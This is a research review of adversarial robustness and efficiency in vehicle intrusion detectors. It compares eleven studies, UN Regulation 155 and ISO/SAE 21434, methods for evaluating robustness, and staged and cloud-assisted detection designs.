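In *Efficient Adversarial Detection Frameworks for Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services in Edge Computing*, Omara and Kantarci (2025) argue that existing work improves either adversarial robustness or efficiency, but not both. Their detector looks for false electricity-meter readings in a service that lets electric cars supply power to local grids. They cite four papers as examples: two on electricity theft, one on speeding up image-recognition networks, and a survey of methods for running AI on small devices. None of the four is about detecting malicious vehicle messages, so their claim needs to be checked separately for vehicle intrusion detectors.

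### Eleven studies compared

The table covers a sample of eleven studies from 2024 to 2026. Each gives figures for ordinary detection and for at least one of robustness, speed and energy. Two of the designs come from the same team, and the table leaves out others such as *CANalyze-AI*, which reports both its memory needs and how much detection it loses under evasion. A dash means that the study's main results do not include that figure.

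| Study | Clean performance | Robust performance | Model size | Time or energy | Measured on target device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloraini and colleagues | F1-score 95% and 97% | F1-score 38% and 79% | – | – | No |
| Longari and colleagues | Average recall 55–76% | Average recall 35–71% | Layer sizes only | – | No |
| Hossain and Moriano | MCC 0.85–0.91 | 46–95% of "reverse light on" frames missed | Under 1,000 weights (neural network) | – | No |
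| Dang and colleagues | 99.5% accuracy | 98.9–99.5% accuracy | About 77,000 weights | 1.6 ms | No, networked research computers |
| Shahriar and colleagues | AUROC 0.89 | False-alarm rate mostly below 5% | Several networks | Under 0.4 ms per network | No, desktop computer |
| Omara and Kantarci | 92.7% accuracy | 82–84% detection under three standard attacks | 1.35 MB | 0.9 s | No, simulation |
| SecCAN (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | 99.97–99.99% accuracy | – | Three small 4-bit layers | 0.037 ms, 0.074 mJ | FPGA development board |
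| Classifier in *Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | 99.998% accuracy | – | About 6,200 weights | 0.25 ms, 0.8 mJ | FPGA development board |
| Xin and colleagues | 92–96% recall | – | Full-precision and 8-bit versions | 0.14 ms per frame, 3.4 W | Yes, a car's own computer |
| Dong and Kotenko | 93% and almost 100% accuracy | – | 156 kB | 0.006 ms | No, unnamed processor |
| Anwer and colleagues | 52% accuracy on VeReMi | – | About 6,800 weights | 0.07 ms | No, desktop computer |

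Eight of the eleven studies measured only robustness or only efficiency. Three measured robustness but neither speed nor energy, and five measured speed or energy but not robustness. The other three, by Dang, Shahriar, and Omara and Kantarci, have figures for both.

The three exceptions are only partial. None of the three teams timed its detector on hardware meant for a vehicle, and only Omara and Kantarci published attack results for the same detector before and after compression. Dang and colleagues measured their system's speed but did not try to make the detector smaller or faster.

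An older and longer list shows a similar pattern. In *Deep Defence on Wheels*, Khandelwal and Shreejith compare 19 earlier CAN detectors. Fourteen of the papers report latency and three report energy use, but the comparison has no column for robustness.

### Different datasets and different goals

One explanation is that two groups of researchers work on separate problems and rarely use each other's tests. Their choice of data supports this. The efficiency studies in the table that use CAN recordings mostly use the Car-Hacking and Survival Analysis datasets, while the robustness studies also use ROAD, ReCAN and recordings from a Kia Soul.

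Even studies that use the same dataset can test entirely different attacks. Longari and colleagues excluded the denial-of-service and fuzzing attacks in Car-Hacking from their experiments because they considered them trivial to detect. SecCAN's test on the same dataset uses only those two attacks.

The studies also have different goals. *A Lightweight Multi-Attack CAN Intrusion Detection System on Hybrid FPGAs* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2024) emphasises a power draw of 2.0 W and a 25% cut in processing time per message. Judging from their papers, hardware engineers and specialists in adversarial examples probably have different training and write for different readers. Lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation, since the SecCAN paper's introduction cites a study on evading another kind of CAN detector.

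Researchers also disagree on what counts as fast enough. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) sets a limit of 10 ms per packet, based on published requirements for safety services such as collision warnings. A detector that takes 10 ms per message can process 100 messages a second, one-twentieth of the 2,000 that Khandelwal and Shreejith aim for. A robustness researcher who accepts the 10 ms limit has little reason to compress a detector. Dang and colleagues' whole system, for example, already meets that limit at 7.76 ms.

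### Near-perfect scores

Easy datasets may also lead researchers to focus on efficiency. The seven detectors that Khandelwal and Shreejith compare have F1-scores between 99.63% and 100% on the forged engine-speed messages in the Car-Hacking dataset. A new detector can improve on these scores by almost nothing, but it can still be several times faster or use a fraction of the energy. The high scores are well documented, but their effect on what researchers choose to study is an inference.

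A quick robustness test on Car-Hacking could also have given developers false reassurance if it used only BIM, the iterative gradient attack. Longari and colleagues tried two versions of BIM against all six of their detectors on this dataset, and every detector still found 100% of the forged messages. DeepFool, however, reduced the simplest autoencoder's recall to 15% on forged engine speeds.

### No agreed attacker

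To add a robustness test to an efficiency study, researchers must first choose an attacker, and published studies define attackers differently. Hossain and Moriano let the attacker change each payload byte by at most five units out of 255, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Longari and colleagues set no fixed limit, and with the DeepFool attack, the largest change to any signal in a message averaged 0.17 on the same scale, almost nine times as much. Omara and Kantarci grade attackers by how much of the detector's training data they have seen, from 20% to 100%.

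Dang and colleagues' strongest attacks can change every input by up to 13. The inputs appear to be decoded signals in ordinary units, so this limit would be much looser for some signals than for others. A change of 13 revolutions per minute is less than 0.1% of the range the engine speed signal can represent, while 13 volts is about half the range for battery voltage.

These differences are clear from the papers. They probably discourage developers from testing robustness, because any choice of attacker will look arbitrary and the results won't be comparable with anyone else's. They also make it impossible to rank the detectors in the table by robustness.

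### Attacking a converted model

Converting a detector to low precision makes its robustness harder to test. To put the classifier from *Deep Defence on Wheels* on an FPGA, Khandelwal and Shreejith had to write their own export software for its recurrent layer and work out undocumented steps in the manufacturer's tools. The resulting circuit outputs a classification but no gradients, so the standard attacks can't run on it directly.

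Still, the obstacle is fairly small. Khandelwal and Shreejith trained the network with simulated rounding in ordinary machine-learning software, which calculates approximate gradients for training. They could use the same gradients to attack the network before the conversion, then replay the altered messages on the circuit. Free software for the standard attacks also exists, and Hossain and Moriano, Dang and colleagues, and Barletta and colleagues all used the same toolbox. Khandelwal and Shreejith have published the classifier's training scripts, so another team could run the missing test.

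The conversion work is documented, but none of the efficiency papers in the table gives it as a reason for leaving out robustness. Measuring efficiency also takes extra work, because a researcher who studies attacks in Python on a workstation would need a suitable chip, the tools to program it and a way to measure its power consumption.

### What the rules require

Two documents govern much of the industry's work on vehicle cybersecurity. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, sets conditions that manufacturers must meet before an authority approves a new type of vehicle. In the European Union, it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard for cybersecurity engineering, to show that their processes satisfy the regulation.

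Paragraph 7.3.7 of the regulation requires manufacturers to take measures that detect and prevent cyberattacks on vehicles of the approved type. The measures must also support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. The paragraph does not require a detector on the CAN bus, let alone a learned one. An annex lists malicious internal messages, such as CAN messages, as a threat that manufacturers should consider measures to detect.

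Paragraph 7.3.6 of the regulation requires the manufacturer to carry out appropriate and sufficient tests before approval to verify that its security measures work. The manufacturer must also have processes for checking whether those measures remain effective against new threats, and it must report on its monitoring to the authority at least once a year. An evasion test could form part of this evidence, but the regulation does not define such a test or specify the attacker's knowledge, a perturbation budget or a minimum detection rate.

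ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers and suppliers to analyse threats, assess the risks, verify that components meet their security specifications and validate the result for the whole vehicle. The "cybersecurity monitoring" it also requires means collecting information about threats and weaknesses, for example from vulnerability reports, rather than watching traffic inside each car. Its examples of tests include fuzz testing, which feeds a component unexpected inputs, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The standard prescribes no particular technology, by design. It contains no test with adversarial examples and sets no limit on a detector's running time or memory.

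Either document would require a manufacturer to address evasion if its own risk assessment identifies evasion as a serious threat. If the assessment overlooks evasion, a detector could pass without ever being tested against it. The effect on research is less certain because these rules don't bind universities, but a test required for approval would at least give researchers a common attacker to evaluate their detectors against.

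### Measuring robustness and efficiency together

Two widely used papers give general guidance on testing robustness: *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues. Neither is about vehicles, but their advice applies to vehicle intrusion detectors with a few additions.

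Researchers should attack the compressed model that the manufacturer will install. Because of gradient masking, they should also test that model with adversarial examples generated on the full-precision version. If the detector is built as a circuit, they need to confirm that the circuit and the simulated model classify the altered messages the same way.

The attacker in the test should know about the defence and adapt to it. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences and got around all of them by tailoring the attack to each one. A test of VehiGAN should therefore attack all the candidate networks together, and a test of Dang and colleagues' system should use an attacker who knows that the detector adds noise to its inputs.

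Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that an attack with many steps does at least as well as one with a single step, and that a larger budget never makes an attack weaker, since the attacker can always choose the smaller change. Published CAN results fail both checks. In Aloraini and Javed's tests, multi-step PGD caused fewer false alarms than single-step FGSM. When Hossain and Moriano raised the FGSM budget from one unit to five for forged maximum speeds, the number of frames that the extra-trees detector missed fell from 276 to 112. These results suggest that a better attack would have succeeded more often.

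A test with several attacks should count the worst outcome for each message, since a real attacker would use whichever attack works. Averages can hide a serious weakness. In Longari and colleagues' engine-speed test, the simplest autoencoder's recall averages 72% over the three attacks but is only 15% against DeepFool.

For vehicles, the altered messages must also be valid and still do harm. Suppose 60 of 100 altered speed messages evade a detector, but 25 of those 60 now report almost the true speed, so only 35 are successful attacks. Researchers who know the signal layout can check this on recorded traffic, but they cannot see how the vehicle would respond.

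The false-alarm rate has to be the same for every version under comparison. Otherwise, a developer could make a compressed detector look more robust just by lowering its alarm threshold. Very low rates take a lot of normal traffic to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent normal inputs, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

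Khandelwal and Shreejith set their autoencoder's threshold at the lowest value that produced no false alarms on 150 normal blocks of traffic. By this formula, the true false-alarm rate could still have been 2%. On separate normal traffic from the Chevrolet Spark, it was 1.8%.

By the same formula, a detector must run for about three hours without a false alarm to show that it raises no more than one an hour. It probably needs to run for longer, because neighbouring messages resemble each other. ROAD has only about three hours of normal traffic in total, and the detector needs some of it for training.

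Finally, researchers should time the finished detector on its intended device, including any defence that runs with it and the wait for a full window of messages. Comparisons across devices mix the effect of the model with that of the chip. For example, Khandelwal and Shreejith report that SecCAN uses about one-fifth as much energy per message as a tree-based detector. But SecCAN ran on an FPGA and the other detector on a Raspberry Pi 4, so the comparison doesn't show which model would use less energy on the same chip.

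### Choosing between designs with a Pareto front

A developer who has measured both robustness and efficiency still has to choose between a more robust design and a more efficient one. One design beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The designs that no other design beats form the Pareto front.

The following made-up figures describe four detectors with the same false-alarm rate, tested on the same chip against the same attacker.

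| Design | Attacks detected under evasion | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 2.0 ms |
| B | 80% | 0.4 ms |
| C | 70% | 0.1 ms |
| D | 65% | 0.3 ms |

Design C detects more attacks than D in less time, so there is no reason to choose D. The other three designs form the front, where detecting more attacks takes more time. Moving from C to B raises detection by ten percentage points and adds 0.3 ms, while moving from B to A raises it by only five points and adds another 1.6 ms. A is too slow for a bus that carries 2,000 frames a second, so the choice is between B and C.

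The choice among designs on the front depends on what else the chip has to do and how much harm a missed attack could cause. Developers can also compare designs on memory, energy or false alarms, but then fewer designs are beaten on every measure, so more of them stay on the front. Small differences may not be reliable, because in a test as small as Dang and colleagues', a single error could push a design off the front.

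The eleven published studies can't be placed on a common trade-off curve between robustness and efficiency because they used different data, attackers and devices. A single team could produce such a curve by training a detector, compressing it to several sizes with and without adversarial training, and testing every version under the same conditions.

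## What happens when a detector must be both robust and cheap?

Omara and Kantarci come closest to such a comparison, but they used electricity readings, so their results are only indirect evidence about messages inside or between vehicles.

### A compressed detector for electricity readings

A machine-learning model processes smart-meter reports of how much electricity each local grid uses. An attacker who alters the readings can keep electric cars from going where a grid needs their power. Omara and Kantarci's detector is a second model, a convolutional network that classifies each input as benign or malicious. They added simulated attacks to data from 70 industrial sites. Some were simple false readings, such as a fixed fraction of the true consumption, and others were adversarial examples.

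The method begins with an architecture search using Bayesian optimisation. The software trains a network design, measures its accuracy and F1-score, and uses the results so far to predict which untried design is likely to do well. It balances trying designs similar to the best ones against trying unfamiliar ones that might be better. The search keeps the top few designs regardless of size.

Each of these networks then goes through training, pruning, 8-bit quantisation and fine-tuning. Omara (2024), in *Optimized AI Detection Methods for Countering Adversarial Attacks Against Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the pruning rule:

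importance of a weight = (g × w)²

Here *w* is the weight and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 has an importance of 0.000025, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.2 has an importance of 0.0004. The rule removes the larger weight first, whereas ordinary pruning by size would remove the smaller one first.

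Fine-tuning recovers some of the accuracy lost in rounding. The software then gives each network a score and keeps the best:

score = accuracy + F1-score + (1 − compressed size / original size)

The table compares the result with the original network and with three versions that each use a single compression method.

| Model | Memory | Inference time | Graphics processor use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
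| Original | 20 MB | 3.2 s | 5% | 94.5% |
| Quantised only | 6.5 MB | 2.74 s | 3.75% | 89.9% |
| Pruned only | 13 MB | 2.4 s | 4.62% | 87% |
| Projected only | 9.5 MB | 2.1 s | 4.30% | 88.5% |
| Full method | 1.35 MB | 0.9 s | 2.68% | 92.7% |

The full method loses only 1.8 points of accuracy, while each method alone loses 4.6 to 7.5. Fine-tuning after quantisation may explain much of the difference. Pruning alone left 65% of the original size and quantisation alone left 32.5%, so the two together should give about 4.2 MB. The final model is less than a third of that size. Either the full method pruned much more heavily or the search found a smaller network to start from, and the published figures don't separate these effects.

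The selection step can also overrate a network that has memorised the validation data, because the software fine-tunes each network on both the training and validation data before scoring it on that same validation data.

### What compression did to detection under attack

The next table shows the share of attacks detected before and after compression, for attackers with 20% or all of the training data. In the last row, the attacker uses a generative network to produce artificial readings.

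| Attack | Attacker has 20% of the data | Attacker has all the data |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.5% → 91.0% | 87.0% → 84.0% |
| BIM | 92.0% → 90.2% | 86.0% → 83.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.5% → 89.6% | 85.0% → 82.3% |
| Generated readings | 85.9% → no figure given | 60.9% → no figure given |

Omara puts the typical loss at 1.5 to 2 percentage points, which holds for the attacker with 20% of the data. The attacker with all the data gains 2.7 to 3 points. This raises the share of missed attacks by about a fifth, from 13% to 16% for FGSM and from 15% to 17.7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The thesis acknowledges a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, but the later paper's abstract describes the method as working "without compromising performance" against these attacks.

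The thesis also tests an attacker who has neither the model nor the training data. Compression lowered detection from 91.9% to 89.3% when the attacker's surrogate resembled the target model, and from 94.8% to 92.4% when it didn't. Detection of simple false readings fell from 95.9% to 94.3%. Compression therefore reduced detection slightly in every test with published figures.

Generated readings are a much bigger problem than compression. An attacker with all the training data evaded the uncompressed detector 39% of the time. Omara and Kantarci describe the further loss after compression as minimal but show it only in a chart. Even if compression caused no further loss, the small detector would still have the large one's serious weakness.

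The "before" figures may describe a different detector. For the first three attacks, an earlier chapter of the thesis gives the same detection rates, at both 20% and 100% access, for a detector based on a generative network. If the figures belong to that detector, the differences in the table don't measure the effect of compression alone.

The attacker is also weaker than the paper's term "white-box" suggests. Full access here means having all the training data, which Longari and colleagues would call a grey-box attack. The attacker seems to design the adversarial examples to fool the model that processes the meter reports, rather than the detector that has to recognise them. An attacker who targeted the detector itself might evade it more often. Omara and Kantarci also give no false-alarm rates for the two versions, so a change in how readily the detector raises an alarm could hide part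 of the loss.

### What the selection score leaves out

The score contains no term for robustness, so the software rates two compressed networks equally if they have the same size, accuracy and F1-score, even when one resists attack better. The good results under attack may therefore be due more to the training data, which included artificial attacks, than to how the software chose the network.

The score also depends heavily on size. Reducing a 20 MB network by 1 MB adds 0.05, as much as raising both accuracy and the F1-score by 2.5 percentage points. A developer could give size less weight and add the detection rate under attack to the score, but would then have to run the attacks on every candidate.

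The quantised, pruned and projected versions have accuracy figures but no detection rates under attack, so it is unclear which step caused the loss of robustness, or whether a developer could avoid it by, for example, pruning less and keeping the 8-bit weights.

Inference time isn't part of the score either. It fell by 72% in a simulation, not on an edge device. The 1.35 MB model would fit in the 2 MB of flash on the smallest microcontroller that Crocioni and colleagues tested, leaving little room for other software. But an inference time of 0.9 seconds per frame would be far too long on a CAN bus, where about 1,800 frames could arrive in that time, though electricity readings may allow a longer wait.

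### Is there a vehicle detector that combines both?

Few, if any, published studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to combine adversarial training with compression on CAN or V2X data. Dang and colleagues used only adversarial training, and Khandelwal and Shreejith used only compression. Zhou and colleagues tested their small decision trees on general network traffic.

S, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-IDS*, compressed a two-stage V2X detector. The first stage learns to reconstruct normal driving data and flags sequences with unusual reconstruction errors. The second stage assigns each flagged sequence to one of 19 known attacks. The researchers removed 40% of the filters, trained the network for ten more epochs and quantised it. The model shrank by 77.2%, inference time fell by about half and performance fell by about 5%, though they don't specify which performance measure they used.

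On a small Jetson Nano computer, the compressed detector took 0.195 seconds per vehicle in a run of 10,000 sequences from 526 vehicles, or about 10 ms per sequence. A car that receives 150 messages a second couldn't run the detector after every message, but it could easily check each sender's messages in separate blocks of 20. The program also used 3.3 GB of memory, so a much smaller model file doesn't necessarily mean low memory use.

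S and colleagues mention earlier work in which detectors failed to recognise adversarial perturbations, but they report no adversarial test of their own. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) describes a 0.40 MB CAN detector with an overall accuracy of 98.5% on several datasets. "Robust" in its title refers to attacks absent from training, not to adversarial examples.

### Staged detection

Instead of making one model both small and robust, a developer can use two. In staged detection, a cheap model judges every input and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive model. The average processing time is:

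average time = t₁ + p × t₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times for the fast and the slow model, and *p* is the share of inputs that reach the slow one. If the fast model takes 0.1 ms, the slow one takes 5 ms and 2% of frames are doubtful, the average is 0.2 ms per frame. On a bus with 2,000 frames a second, the slow model alone would need ten times the available time, but the combination would use 40% of it.

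The saving depends on the cheap model clearing most inputs without help, and any malicious message that it clears never reaches the expensive model:

share of attacks detected = a + u × r

In this formula, *a* is the share of attacks that the lightweight first model flags at once, *u* is the share it passes to the more compute-intensive second model, and *r* is the share of those that the second model detects. Suppose the first model flags 70% of attacks, passes on 20% and clears 10%. If the second model detects 90% of the attacks it receives, the system detects 88% of all attacks. Even a perfect second model would raise this to only 90%.

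In the two-stage V2X detector, the second stage cannot correct the first stage's missed anomalies. S and colleagues report a recall of 92.79% for the first stage, but this is the average of its recall on normal data (99.67%) and on anomalous data (85.9%). The first stage therefore missed about 14% of the anomalous data.

An attacker may be able to evade a staged detector just by making its lightweight model confident that a malicious message is normal, without fooling the more computationally demanding model. Running both models on every message, as Khandelwal and Shreejith do with their classifier and autoencoder, prevents this but gives up the saving in computation.

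### Sending doubtful cases to the cloud

The model that needs more computation can run on a more powerful computer in the vehicle, on a roadside unit or in a data centre. *CANMentor* describes the data-centre option for CAN traffic. A recurrent network of less than 1 MB classifies windows of 64 frames in the car. If its confidence in a verdict is below 90%, the car sends the window to a cloud language model adapted to CAN data. The car also sends a random 0.5% of the other windows, because the small model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

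To protect the driver's data, the car uploads altered frames instead of the originals. A generator flips 35% to 40% of the bits, choosing flips that change the small model's response as little as possible, and the cloud model learns to classify these altered windows. If the cloud model's answer arrives before a time limit, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car keeps its own classification. The car also retrains the small model on all the cloud model's answers, including late ones.

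On doubtful windows, the cloud model was 39 to 42 percentage points more accurate than the small one. Retraining also helped simulated vehicles that had few training examples of some attacks. One had only two training windows with a forged coolant temperature, and retraining raised its F1-score for that attack from 0.01 to between 0.84 and 0.93.

These gains are for attacks that were rare in training. The attacker in *CANMentor* doesn't try to fool the models. An adversarial example that the small model confidently accepts would reach the cloud only through the random sample. If an attack produced 100 such windows and the car sampled each independently, the chance of uploading at least one would be 39%.

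The cloud's answer may also arrive too late. At 2,000 frames a second, a window of 64 frames takes 32 ms to fill, and the upload and the answer add to that delay. By then, an ECU may already have acted on a forged frame. Cloud answers are therefore better suited to investigating an attack and improving the small model than to blocking individual frames. An attacker who interrupted the connection would also leave the car with only the small model.

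### TrustGuard at the roadside

*TrustGuard* (Mohamed, Maatouk and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among an edge device, a nearby computer that serves several devices, and the cloud. The system checks camera images and traffic video for adversarial changes, such as altered pictures of road signs. It doesn't analyze CAN or V2X messages.

The edge device, a Raspberry Pi 4, converts each input into its frequency components and compares them with those of earlier inputs. Small adversarial changes often appear as unusual high-frequency patterns. If the combined anomaly score exceeds a threshold, the device filters out the suspicious components. The nearby computer checks whether readings from different sensors are consistent with each other and with physical limits, such as a vehicle's maximum acceleration. The cloud retrains the models and distributes updates.

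The full system was 92.6% accurate at recognising adversarial inputs, and processing on the edge device took 23 ms. The edge layer alone was 79.8% accurate and took 18 ms. The higher accuracy therefore depends on all three layers, and the edge device would misclassify about one input in five if it lost its connection. The nearby computer takes another 18 ms, so an input that needs both devices would take at least 41 ms plus transmission time if the steps run in sequence.

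Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms for each frame, so the edge device could keep up. But the false-alarm rate averaged 3.7%, or about one false alarm a second per camera if the system checked every frame. The system missed 4.1% of FGSM examples and 16.7% of simulated physical attacks, such as patterns on a road sign.

Some of the efficiency figures are implausible. Mohamed and colleagues report 2.1 joules per input on the edge device, but using that much energy in 23 ms would require 91 watts, several times what a Raspberry Pi's power supply can deliver. Their "robustness score" combines accuracy, which counts for half, with time and energy. Removing the two upper layers lowers this score from 87.4 to 59.3. The drop in accuracy accounts for only 6.4 of the 28 points lost, and the shorter processing time should have raised the score. Only an enormous increase in energy use could explain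 the rest.

The comparison with other defences is also weak, because the sources cited for several of the competing methods are surveys or work from other fields, including medicine. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only known types of attack. An attacker who knew about the frequency check could try to keep changes within the normal frequency pattern. The device also adds every input it accepts to its record of normal data, so a series of slightly unusual inputs might gradually change what it treats as normal.

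### Thirty-seven staged malware detectors

The most thorough test of staged detection comes from outside the vehicle field. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built 37 versions of a system that examines Windows programs. The experiment isolates a mechanism that a staged vehicle detector could share, although the results aren't evidence about vehicles.

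Each version has three levels. The first compares a file with lists of known malicious patterns and known safe files. The second, a group of decision trees, uses the file's contents to estimate the probability that it is malicious. The third runs the program in an emulator and uses a neural network to judge its behaviour. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file, compared with 0.26 seconds to prepare a file for the second level.

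The standard version sends every file that the second level considers safe to the emulator for another check. The other 36 filter more strictly, using a cut-off δ:

- if the probability of malware is at most δ, the system accepts the file
- if it is at least 1 − δ, the system blocks the file
- anything in between goes to the emulator

Raising δ sends fewer files to the emulator. At the highest setting, 0.037, the version that trained fastest still found about 96% of unaltered malware, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. Filtering therefore seems very worthwhile for ordinary files.

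Ponte and colleagues then altered 700 malicious programs in ways that preserved their function. They tested four attackers, from one who knew nothing about the system to one who knew both the patterns in the first level and the model in the second. They counted a program as missed if any of the available attacks hid it.

The standard version was the most robust in almost every test. A high δ made evasion easier, because a file could avoid the emulator by getting a probability below δ from the second level. Filtering the training data weakened the detector further. At the highest setting, the third level learned from 3,373 reports instead of 67,611 and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

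Moderate filtering reduced detection much less. With an intermediate δ, the number of attacks detected by even the least robust family of designs fell on average by less than 10% compared with the standard version. The most robust filtered versions also had intermediate values of δ, so less filtering wasn't always safer. A developer therefore has to test several cut-offs under attack, since results on unaltered files would favour the highest.

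In the standard version, the first level stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know its patterns, but only about 25% when the attacker did. In a vehicle, simple rules in front of a learned detector could similarly become much less effective if an attacker extracted them from one car.

The experiment probably underestimates the danger to all 37 versions. Ponte and colleagues prepared attacks against the first two levels or a surrogate and then tried them on the whole system. They didn't optimise any attack against the whole system or try to fool the emulator.

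### Attacks that slow a detector

The altered programs also slowed the malware detectors, even when they didn't evade detection. They were larger, so the second level took longer to read them, and more of them reached the emulator. The attacks weren't designed to slow the detectors, and Ponte and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to overload the third level to future work.

The first cause doesn't apply to a standard CAN bus, where a payload can't exceed eight bytes. The second could affect any staged detector. In the earlier example, where the second model takes 5 ms, the system keeps up with 2,000 frames a second as long as at most 8% of frames are doubtful. If that share rose to 20%, the average time would be 1.1 ms per frame, and each second of traffic would take 2.2 seconds to process. Attacks would then wait behind harmless but doubtful messages. Average energy use rises for the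 same reason, and can be calculated by replacing the times in the formula with energy per verdict.

Delays can grow much faster than the load on a processor. Omara measured how long tasks waited as other work took up more of the graphics processor. The wait was 0.3 seconds at 5% use, 7.5 seconds at 50% and 35 seconds at 75%, while the detector's own inference time stayed between 2 and 3.3 seconds. A published inference time can therefore be a poor guide to the delay on a busy device.

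Detectors that perform the same calculations for every input don't have this weakness. SecCAN, for example, takes the same time whatever the payload contains, so an attacker could increase its workload only by sending more frames, and the speed of the bus limits how many can be sent.

Systems that adjust their defences to the apparent threat need more care. TrustGuard, for example, gives security more computing power when it detects signs of an attack, so repeated false signs might take that power away from traffic management. Even without deliberate overload, its processing time rose from 21 ms with ten connected devices to 65 ms with 1,000.

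A developer can limit the damage by capping the time or the number of inputs that the compute-intensive model may use. The system then needs a rule for doubtful messages that arrive after the cap is reached. Accepting them lets attacks through, but an attacker can cause false alarms if the system flags them. The system can also keep the lightweight model's classification, as *CANMentor* does when the cloud responds late. This preserves the response time but skips the second check when an attacker may be causing the delay.
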